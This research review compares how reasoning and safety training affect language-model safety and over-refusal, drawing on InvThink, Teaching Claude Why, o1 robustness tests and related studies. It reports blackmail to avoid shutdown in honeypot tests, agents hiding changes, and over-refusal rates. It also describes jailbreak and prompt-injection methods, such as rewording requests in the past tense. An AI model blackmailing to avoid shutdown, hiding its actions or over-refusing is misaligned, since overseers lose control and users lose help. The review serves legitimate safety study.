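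InvThink can be used as a prompt or as training. For the training version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote traces for about 30,000 conversations from a public safety dataset, with an average of 2.4 harms each. Some models then went through reinforcement learning on a fifth of the data. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a moderation classifier scored each one's risk in several categories. The reward was 1 minus the highest score. A refusal contains almost nothing risky, so it earns close to the full reward whether or not the request was harmful.

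Kim and colleagues used three tests. SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. TRIDENT has 2,652 harmful requests that violate professional ethics in law, medicine or finance, and judges rate each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. The third test, Insider Threat, comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study that put models in fictional companies and left them no ethical way to reach their goals. The table gives the results for Qwen-3-8B.

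| Method | SafetyBench: correct answers | TRIDENT: harmfulness | Insider Threat: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 76% | 3.12 | 7% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 83% | 2.91 | 10% |
| Prompt to be safe | 84% | 2.39 | 6% |
| InvThink prompt | 85% | 2.02 | 2% |
| Training on ordinary safety examples | 82% | 1.95 | 4% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 85% | 1.62 | 2% |
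| InvThink training | 87% | 1.58 | 1% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 89% | 1.22 | 0% |

The researchers also tested the prompts on models from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and InvThink had the best TRIDENT score at nearly every size. Its lead over the prompt telling models to be safe grew with model size among Google's Gemma models but not among the Qwen models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges. InvThink came first under each judge separately, so its lead probably isn't explained by Gemini, which also wrote the training traces, favoring answers that resembled its own. A more serious problem is that TRIDENT contains only harmful requests, so a model can improve its score just by refusing more readily.

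SafetyBench is more informative here, because refusing to answer a multiple-choice question earns no points. On that test, the InvThink prompt beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 2 percentage points on Qwen-3-8B and 4 points on Gemma-7B, and tied on Qwen-2.5-7B. Most of InvThink's lead over ordinary reasoning therefore comes from tests where refusing raises the score.

Another weakness of the comparison between the two kinds of training is that the InvThink examples contain new answers, written to fit the constraints, as well as new traces. Better answers in the training data could explain some of the gain even if the model learned nothing from the lists of harms.

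### What happened when the model listed goals instead

Kim and colleagues tested whether it matters that the model thinks about failure. They rewrote 23,063 training examples so that the trace listed positive goals instead of harms, while keeping the prompts, structure and total length the same. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B once on each version, with identical settings.

Neither the model that listed harms nor the one that listed goals gave a harmful answer on StrongREJECT, and both got a perfect safety rate on TRIDENT. Their average harmfulness scores were 1.23 and 1.01, respectively. In a check of 150 outputs per model, each model always wrote the kind of trace it had learned. But both refused 98% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The training examples contained only refusals, and the researchers describe the result as a "refusal-machine".

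This is a serious problem for the claim that reasoning about consequences made the models safer. A model can write a careful analysis of possible harms even if its whole safety score comes from having learned to refuse. The experiment doesn't show that the content of reasoning never matters, though, because the tests couldn't distinguish between two models that both refused nearly everything. It's also unclear how far the finding applies to the models in the main results. Those models were trained on more examples, and the Qwen-2.5-7B version scored 1.71 on TRIDENT, so it was probably less extreme.

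Kim and colleagues conclude that the balance between safety and helpfulness depends on the reinforcement learning stage, not the direction of reasoning. They cite over-refusal rates of 98% after training on examples alone and 36.1% after reinforcement learning. However, the first figure is for Qwen-2.5-7B and the second for Qwen-3-8B, so the difference could come from the models themselves or their training data. The researchers also did not apply reinforcement learning to the goal-listing model, so a benefit from listing harms could still appear at that stage.

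The main results show little sign of such a benefit. On Qwen-3-8B, reinforcement learning lowered harmfulness by 0.36 points after InvThink training and by 0.33 after ordinary safety training. On the other two models, it helped slightly more after ordinary safety training (0.24 against 0.18 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.32 against 0.25 on Gemma-7B). The gains from reinforcement learning didn't seem to depend on traces about harm.

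XSTest also includes harmful prompts that resemble the harmless ones, so we can estimate how well a model tells them apart. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-3-8B refused 92.7% of the harmful prompts and 36.1% of the harmless ones, which puts the two groups about 1.81 standard deviations apart in the bell-curve model. The researchers then added a penalty for refusing prompts that a safety judge considered harmless. Refusals fell to 92.0% of harmful prompts and 32.0% of harmless ones, and the distance rose to about 1.87. The penalty therefore made the model a little less cautious but hardly better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. We can't tell whether the training as a whole improved this ability without XSTest results for the original Qwen-3-8B.

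### Training Claude on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of refusal-only data because its most successful examples show Claude helping someone. The researchers wanted to reduce the misbehavior seen in Anthropic's 2025 study. In the best-known scenario, Claude reads a company's email and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which Claude could use for blackmail. The researchers averaged results over this scenario and two others, about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They call these tests honeypots because each tempts the model to misbehave.

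Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. Both date from 2025 and are several generations old. One advantage of their age is that Anthropic finished pretraining them before it published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about the test from that publication.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on cases much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and a judge kept only transcripts in which the model declined the unethical option. Training on these transcripts had a small effect. The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. In the new answers, the model made the same choices but discussed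 the ethics of the situation at greater length.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

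The advice data differs most from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much network capacity automated defenses should control without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs, suggests ways to speed up approvals and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Training on such conversations matched the best result from test-like data while using about 1/28 as much text. The post's introduction describes the remaining misbehavior as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.

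Training on test-like cases reduced misbehavior in the honeypots but not in a broader automated audit, where the advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. A production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on test-like cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

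These results are good evidence that some alignment training carries over from conversation to action, but weaker evidence that the reasons are what carry over. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Training on the unrevised drafts only reduced misbehavior from 22% to 19%. Those drafts were also advice on ethical problems, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so ethical advice alone was not enough. The revision may have helped by improving the reasons, but it may also have helped by changing the tone or the advice itself.

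Which model writes the training examples may matter too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied how Google's Gemini acquires unwanted traits from examples written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the blackmail behavior, while dropping the prompts did not. A model's tendencies can apparently pass to a model trained on its examples, even when the examples look fine. This could explain why the filtered transcripts helped Claude so little, since Sonnet 4 was itself prone to blackmail. If so, the extra instruction may have worked by changing how the model that wrote the examples behaved throughout, with the added reasoning as only one sign of the change.

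Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues improved generalization without adding any reasons. They took ordinary reinforcement learning chat exercises, left the user's message unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the task didn't need. Scores on the honeypots then improved faster. Part of the original problem may therefore have been that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools.

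Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that behaved better after training on such documents kept their lead through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related project, Anthropic reports that teaching models the content of their specification improves how they generalize from later alignment training. These gains might come from understanding the reasons behind good behavior. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well, in which case the training may only have changed the model's idea of how an AI behaves.

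### How broad the improvement is

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same post, reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, while Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of generalization because Anthropic had trained it on similar cases. Models from Opus 4.5 onward had the broader training instead, so their scores are stronger evidence, although the scenario was well known by then and these models might have recognized it.

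*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gave a much less optimistic assessment. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This assessment is based on experience rather than a controlled experiment, but it comes from the same company seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and covers newer models. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

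The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that one kind of training generalized better than another on three honeypots and one audit, but not that it generalizes to everything a more capable agent might do. In later simulations, Anthropic found agents that altered records, hid code changes and mislabeled a transcript, despite the progress on blackmail. Lindsey's assessment is probably the better guide to what a developer should expect by default, while the advice experiment shows that carefully chosen training data can do considerably better on at least some unfamiliar tests.

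### Learning from reasons and reasoning before acting

Reasons can affect a model during training and at *inference*, when the trained model is in use. Training on explanations may change what the model tends to do, even if it later answers immediately. Writing a reasoning trace at inference may help the model work out a case it would otherwise get wrong. Evidence that training on explanations changes behavior doesn't necessarily show that writing a trace helps.

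Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, Claude's reasoning trace, in the honeypot and advice training data, so Claude learned from the explanations in its visible answers. They didn't compare how the trained model acts with and without reasoning first, so their results don't show that thinking before acting made it safer. In a printed example from the blackmail test, the advice-trained model reasons at length about five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and decides to accept the shutdown. Training may have changed this decision by improving the reasoning, or it may have made Claude unwilling to blackmail even without reasoning first.

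The InvThink prompt, by contrast, is used only at inference and doesn't change the model itself. Across the three main models, it lowered average harmfulness on TRIDENT from 3.22 to 2.19, compared with 2.62 for the prompt that asked for safe behavior. Asking for a list of harms changed the answers, though some of the change may have been extra refusal. But some stronger models didn't benefit. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3 had safety scores of 70% to 73% whether the prompt asked for ordinary reasoning, safe behavior or a list of harms. These models already had extensive safety training and reasoned by default, so the extra instruction may have been redundant.

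Models trained with InvThink both learn from reasoning and write it out before they answer. So do models trained with deliberative alignment or with OpenAI's anti-scheming training, which adapts deliberative alignment to discourage covert misbehavior. To separate the effect of learning from reasons from the effect of reasoning before answering, researchers could train one model with reasons and another without, then test each with its reasoning turned on and off. If the model trained with reasons were still safer than the other with reasoning off, the training would have changed its behavior directly. If its advantage disappeared, the benefit would depend on reasoning at inference.

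This test works best on models that need to write their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Such a model might still reason about consequences with its trace turned off, so any advantage that remains could come from hidden reasoning as well as from changed habits.

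## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Researchers can vary how long many reasoning models think before answering without changing anything else about the model. This avoids the main problem with comparing o1 and GPT-4o, which differ in far more than their reasoning. If a model resists attacks better when it thinks longer, the extra thinking must be responsible. However, the extra thinking may have made the model more willing to refuse rather than improved its judgment.

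### OpenAI's test of o1-preview and o1-mini

OpenAI ran the first large experiment of this kind. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much *inference-time compute*, the computation a model spends on a request, o1-preview and o1-mini used. For these models, more compute mostly means a longer reasoning trace. The researchers controlled it with the same setting that makes the models work longer on any problem. They did not train the models against the attacks they tested or, except in some image tests, warn them that an attack was coming.

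The simplest tasks were sums, multiplications and harder mathematics problems. Each prompt told the model to ignore a marked block of text, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. One attack filled the block with worked examples that all gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. In another, a second language model wrote the block, learned how the attempt had failed and tried again, up to 25 times.

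More thinking made both models more resistant to attack. The attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the models thought longer, however many worked examples the attacker used. A stronger attack, which requires access to the model's internals, optimizes the numbers that the model receives in place of words. Longer thinking also helped against this attack on nearly all tasks, but a large enough attack still worked. In a test closer to real use, the models answered factual questions from a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a certain word. The attacker's success rate dropped to zero in most settings when the models thought long enough.

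In these tasks the attacker wants one particular output, such as the answer 42, so grading is almost mechanical. The grader only has to check whether the model gave that output, regardless of how politely the model phrased its answer or how much policy it quoted in its trace. On the web-page task, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human graders every time. So a grader's preference for a certain style can't explain the gains.

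More refusals or arithmetic mistakes could in principle explain these gains, because both count as failed attacks. Similarly, the times-seven attack failed at the lowest amounts of thinking, probably because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. But o1 models generally solve more problems when they think longer, so refusals and mistakes probably don't explain the later gains.

### Requests that leave room for interpretation

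The results on harmful requests were much less clear. In one test, the attacking model received a harmful question from StrongREJECT and could use any wording to get relevant information out of o1. It succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long o1 thought. It usually tried early on to remove the harmful intent. For example, it turned a question about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines into a general request to compare privacy tools. A helpful answer to the new request doesn't violate OpenAI's policy, but the grader scored it against the original question. The researchers therefore attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and the policy.

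Past-tense versions of the questions caused the same difficulty. The attack with worked examples succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original questions but up to 25% on the past-tense versions, and longer thinking didn't seem to help. One answer that the grader marked as a failure described how people had plagiarized academic work in the past, which poses little danger.

This explanation fits the printed examples, but Zaremba and colleagues don't say how many of the failures were harmless in this way, so some may have been real. And if an attacker can get useful details by asking an innocent-sounding question, the policy has a gap that longer thinking can't close. The researchers compare the model to a judge and its safety specification to the law, but they tested only the model. A safe model must also tell instructions from data, and it needs a good specification that it knows well.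 The researchers claim only that thinking helps a model apply its specification to unfamiliar cases.

More thinking did help on another test, which was graded by a model rather than mechanically. The researchers combined 60 harmful questions with 35 fixed jailbreaks and found that goodness@0.1, the score against the most effective jailbreaks, rose almost steadily with thinking time. Thinking may have helped because a fixed jailbreak usually leaves the harmful aim recognizable. But the test didn't include harmless requests in the same jailbreaks, so the models may simply have refused more often.

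Forty human red teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried every prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
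| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The red teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. The success rates in the second row probably exaggerate the benefit of thinking, because the prompts tried at the lowest level had all worked against longer thinking, while those tried at the highest level had all worked against shorter thinking and were presumably weaker.

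The amount of thinking researchers assign can affect safety differently from the amount a model happens to use. At every assigned level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest thinking than on cases of median length. In these long traces, the model often seemed stuck in an unproductive loop. Difficult prompts might also cause both long traces and failures. Researchers who only correlate trace length with safety could therefore conclude that thinking does harm, even where assigning more of it helps.

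### Small open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing, which directly controls the length of the trace. When a trace reached its budget, they inserted a marker that ends the thinking and prompted the model for a final answer. If the model was about to stop sooner, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

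The researchers first scored only the final answers, then checked whether the trace contained unsafe or forbidden text. The table gives the share of cases that passed, with examples from individual models where the researchers report them.

| Test | Final answer, from shortest to longest budget | Trace, from shortest to longest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an instruction planted in a document | QwQ-32B rises from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B falls from about 90% to under 20% |
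| Keeping a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B rises from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B falls by about 60% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stays around 70% | Models fall by 20% to 40% |

The final answers match the pattern in OpenAI's results. More thinking helped when the prompt stated a clear rule, such as not to follow any instruction in the document, but made little difference on harmful requests. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because a model forced to stop thinking after 100 tokens often has to answer in the middle of a thought.

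Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are ambiguous and that more reasoning can't resolve the ambiguity. That is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways. For harmful requests, the model had to rely on rules it had learned in training, while the other prompts spelled the rules out. The harmful requests were also often explicit, so a model could recognize them without much thought. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) supports this last explanation with evidence that a model's refusal is largely predictable from the start of its reasoning trace. OpenAI's experiment somewhat favors the ambiguity explanation, because more thinking also helped o1 follow unambiguous rules from the company's specification.

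Reasoning looked worse in an experiment that compared it with no thinking at all. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. These requests were disguised, unlike the more direct ones that Wu and colleagues used, and reasoning may have led the models to accept the disguise. Thinking may also have made the models more likely to answer requests of every kind, but the test can't show this because it included only harmful requests.

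Wu and colleagues found that longer thinking made only minor differences on harmful requests across the 12 models they tested. Some of these models had been trained with STAR-1, which teaches safety reasoning. The result therefore doesn't fit the expectation that longer thinking would help only models that have learned to reason about safety, as OpenAI's o-series models have.

### When the trace counts as output

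The falling scores in the last column of the table above look alarming, but they partly follow from the way the researchers counted. Suppose that every token in a trace has at least a small chance p of being forbidden, for example because it is part of a secret. The chance that a trace of L tokens contains at least one forbidden token is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing forbidden text, the chance that a trace contains any is about 1% at 100 tokens and about 80% at 16,000. Extending a trace can add forbidden text but can't remove any, so it can't improve the score. A model might even repeat a planted instruction in its trace only to explain why it won't follow it.

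A lower score on this measure therefore doesn't mean that the model's judgment got worse. Whether the lower score matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a secret can read it in a visible trace, and a trace can contain dangerous instructions even if the final answer is a refusal. But someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the final answer, so a bad trace doesn't help them much if the answer is still good.

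Hiding the trace doesn't always solve the problem, because some models can use tools while they reason. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls in their traces. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but this fell to about 87% as the budget grew to 8,000. With real tools, an unsafe call could do harm before the model reaches its final answer.

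### The RICH hypothesis

Longer thinking helped less against attacks on images. Attack-Bard is a set of 200 images with small changes that make models misidentify what they show. These images fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of thinking. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model that has learned to follow instructions and has also seen distorted images may be able to combine the two and follow an instruction about a distorted image. If the model can't make sense of the image, it has no reliable information to reason from.

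To test this, the researchers compared three related models that differ in how much adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) they received. LLaVA-v1.5 had none, FARE-LLaVA had a little and Delta2-LLaVA had a lot. When attacked, they averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 on four image tests, so the researchers treat their robustness as low, medium and high.

One experiment tested whether giving a model a rule and the start of an answer that follows it is enough to protect the model from attack. The models had to describe a photo of baseball players with an insult printed on it, while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make them repeat the insult. In the protected condition, the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the image, and the researchers started its answer with a proper description of the players, so the model could obey the rule just by ending its answer there.

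The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the high-robustness model's loss was 12.4 without protection and 21.1 with it, while the medium model's was 7.0 without and 7.2 with. The low-robustness model had a loss of 2.0 without protection and complied fully with the attack when protected. So a model can have a clear rule and compliant text in its context and be no safer. By analogy, a reasoning trace full of correct policy language might not protect a model either, though here the researchers wrote the text instead of the model reaching it by reasoning. The averages also come from only two runs.

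McDonald and colleagues next varied the amount of computation by repeating the protective instruction in the prompt. The table shows the average number of rounds an attacker needed to make a model misreport an object's color, shape or texture.

| Robustness and size of the pixel changes | No instruction | Instruction once | Instruction five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, large changes | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
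| Medium, large changes | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| High, large changes | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| Low, small changes | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Medium, small changes | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

With small changes, the attacker never broke the high-robustness model within 100 rounds. The instruction clearly helped this model most, as RICH predicts. But about two-thirds of the model's gain under large changes came from adding the instruction once, and repeating a sentence is different from reasoning about it. The medium model's gain under small changes is also uncertain, because its averages have standard errors of about seven rounds.

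In the most relevant experiments, the three models actually reasoned step by step about Attack-Bard images. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5% for the low-robustness model, from 56% to 65.5% for the medium one and from 62% to 73% for the high one. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the difference between the smallest and largest gains is just nine images. InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, provides better evidence. Longer thinking significantly improved its resistance to attacks only after the researchers had retrained its image-processing part to withstand them. The reasoning part stayed the same, so better perception must have made the extra thinking useful.

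These results apply only partly to refusals of text requests. Altered pixels stop a model from seeing what is in an image, while a model can usually still read a disguised request. The closest match in text is a cipher or language the model barely knows, where longer thinking would help little until the model could decode the words. RICH doesn't explain failures in which the model understands the request. In the long-context experiment described earlier, GPT-oss-20b could piece together scattered aims, yet it often fulfilled the harmful ones. The hypothesis is also harder to test in text, because researchers can measure how much they have changed an image but have no similar measure of how far a persuasive story is from a model's training data.

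### Claude with and without extended thinking

None of these experiments measured whether longer thinking also changes how often a model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports this for four models, none of them still current. Its harder test has 70,000 harmful prompts that obscure the user's intent and 70,000 harmless ones, many with elaborate justifications. Each model answered with and without extended thinking.

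| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Over-refusal, thinking off | Over-refusal, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.58% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% | 1.65% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% | 1.81% | 7.15% | 4.87% |

Over-refusal fell in all four models, so thinking didn't work by making Claude more cautious. Both Opus models gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests they got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, although they had little room to improve. Sonnet 4.5 refused less than half as many harmless requests, and the change in its rate of harmful answers was within the margin of error. In the bell-curve model, the distance between harmful and harmless requests for Sonnet 4.5 grew from about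 3.3 to 3.7 standard deviations.

Thinking affected Haiku 4.5 differently. It nearly doubled the model's rate of harmful answers and reduced over-refusal, but the distance between harmful and harmless requests stayed at about 3.8, so the model became more permissive without getting better at telling them apart. But on Anthropic's easier, handwritten test, thinking reduced both of Haiku's error rates. Perhaps thinking helps Haiku recognize openly harmful requests but also leads it to find innocent explanations for vague ones.

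According to Anthropic, Sonnet often took a detailed backstory as a sign that the user was inventing a legitimate purpose. For example, it refused to tell a user who claimed to be a medical student about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet may have improved with more time to think because it paid more attention to the question itself.

The effect of thinking on whether models follow instructions planted by an attacker varied from test to test. On a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed against Opus 4.6 was 14.8% without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. Anthropic couldn't see the test scenarios and doesn't know why. On Anthropic's other tests, Opus 4.6 did equally well or slightly better with thinking. Some of those differences are tiny. On one computer-use test, thinking lowered the attack success rate after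 200 attempts from 85.7% to 78.6%, but this is probably a difference of one test goal, since every rate in that comparison is a multiple of one-fourteenth.

The older models don't show a consistent benefit either. With thinking on, attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded less often in coding (70% after 200 attempts, compared with 87.5% without thinking) but more often in web browsing (54.2% of scenarios, compared with 49.4%). Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. These mixed results differ from the steady gains in the o1 and open-model experiments. Longer thinking may help agents less because they often have to work out for themselves which instructions come from the user, whereas the prompt in the mathematics tasks marked exactly which text to ignore.

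Such comparisons have since become harder. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, always uses thinking, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and Claude Mythos 5.1. For models that can answer with or without thinking, Anthropic now combines the two modes' results on harmful and harmless requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in the standard test but gave harmful answers to 5.3% of the harmful ones, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 5. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted as harmful. Because Fable 5.1 can't answer without thinking, outsiders can't test whether its reasoning makes it more permissive, as reasoning did with Haiku 4.5.

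## Better discrimination or more refusal

A fall in harmful compliance means little without the over-refusal rate, and Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models show that the two don't always improve together. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic reported the reverse pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1, similar to the Fable 5.1 results in the previous section. It also reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests safely at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

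### Measuring discrimination and the threshold

The bell-curve model used in earlier sections comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer tells a signal from noise from how readily the observer reports one. Here the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Discrimination, written d′, and the refusal threshold, written c, are then

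d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d′ is the distance between the centers of the harmless and harmful curves in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. When c is 0, the model makes both kinds of error equally often. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

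In the first section's example, where harmful compliance fell from 30% to 10% and over-refusal rose from 5% to 19%, d′ stays at 2.17 while c drops from 0.56 to −0.20.

The formulas rely on the earlier assumption that the two curves have equal spread. They can't be used when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts.

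Both d′ and c depend on the test prompts. A set of obviously harmful prompts gives a higher d′ than a set of disguised ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. Therefore, d′ and c are only comparable between models that answered the same prompts.

Changing the system prompt can easily move a model's refusal threshold without improving its discrimination. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. The average threshold, c, was 0.55 when the prompt stressed answering and 0.30 when it stressed refusing, and it was lower under the refusal prompt for all 13 models. More specific instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36,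 while discrimination, d′, barely changed (2.36 and 2.41). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, moving c from 0.55 to 0.30 would cut harmful compliance from about 26% to 18% and raise over-refusal from 4% to 7%. The three proprietary models responded to only 28 to 30 requests each, and the automated labels matched a human rater's on just 69% of a sample of their responses.

Training can also change only the threshold. Dong and colleagues studied when models judge that they should use a tool, rather than when they refuse. They pushed a model's internal activity in a direction that made it more ready to act, then trained the original model on the altered copy's outputs. In four models, the threshold moved without a significant change in discrimination, and the shift carried over to six other benchmarks. A general readiness to refuse could carry over to new distributions in the same way, so transfer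 alone doesn't show that a model has learned to judge new cases. Deliberative alignment has a similar structure, since it trains a model on answers written with the safety specification in the prompt, so it could pass on a lower threshold for refusal along with any better judgment.

### Thinking on and off

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora measured both error rates for four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The 2,500 harmful prompts included 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts about risks to national security and public safety. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three collections meant to expose over-refusal. Four guard models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 answers with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority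 outcomes.

Thinking left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. No model improved on both error rates. With thinking on, the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Under a more lenient measure that counted any shift in a prompt's refusal rate, only Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception to this pattern. Forcing the models to keep thinking after they would have stopped changed little.

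This is good evidence against a large benefit from thinking in open models of this size, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, because a model's harmful compliance can rise even as it gets better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, if it also becomes more permissive. The Claude Opus models in the previous section did improve on both rates, though the effect can depend on the test. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that thinking lowered Opus 4.5's over-refusal on Anthropic's harder test but raised it on the standard one.

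Thinking sometimes changes how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 with thinking on and off, and the rate of non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But in Qwen3-32B, thinking reduced the share of bare refusals from 18.3% to 8.9% and raised the share of refusals that gave ethical reasons from 75.4% to 82.9%. A judge that favors explanations would score this model higher with thinking on, even though its rate of non-compliance barely changed. The other models didn't show this shift in style.

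### Nine defenses

Ri and colleagues also tested nine methods for making reasoning models safer. Three add safety reminders or checks to the trace during inference. The other six retrain the model, and include STAR-1 and STAIR, mentioned earlier. ThinkSafe trains a model on safety reasoning that the model itself generated, and RAPO rewards safety reasoning whose depth suits the complexity of the request.

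No defense lowered both error rates on any of the four models. Ri and colleagues conclude that existing defenses mostly trade one kind of error for the other. They report only the two rates, so the d′ and c values below were calculated for this report using the formulas above.

| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 0.43 → 0.63 | 1.34 → −0.18 |
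| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 0.26 → 0.93 | 0.67 → −0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 0.76 → 0.47 | −0.25 → 0.81 |

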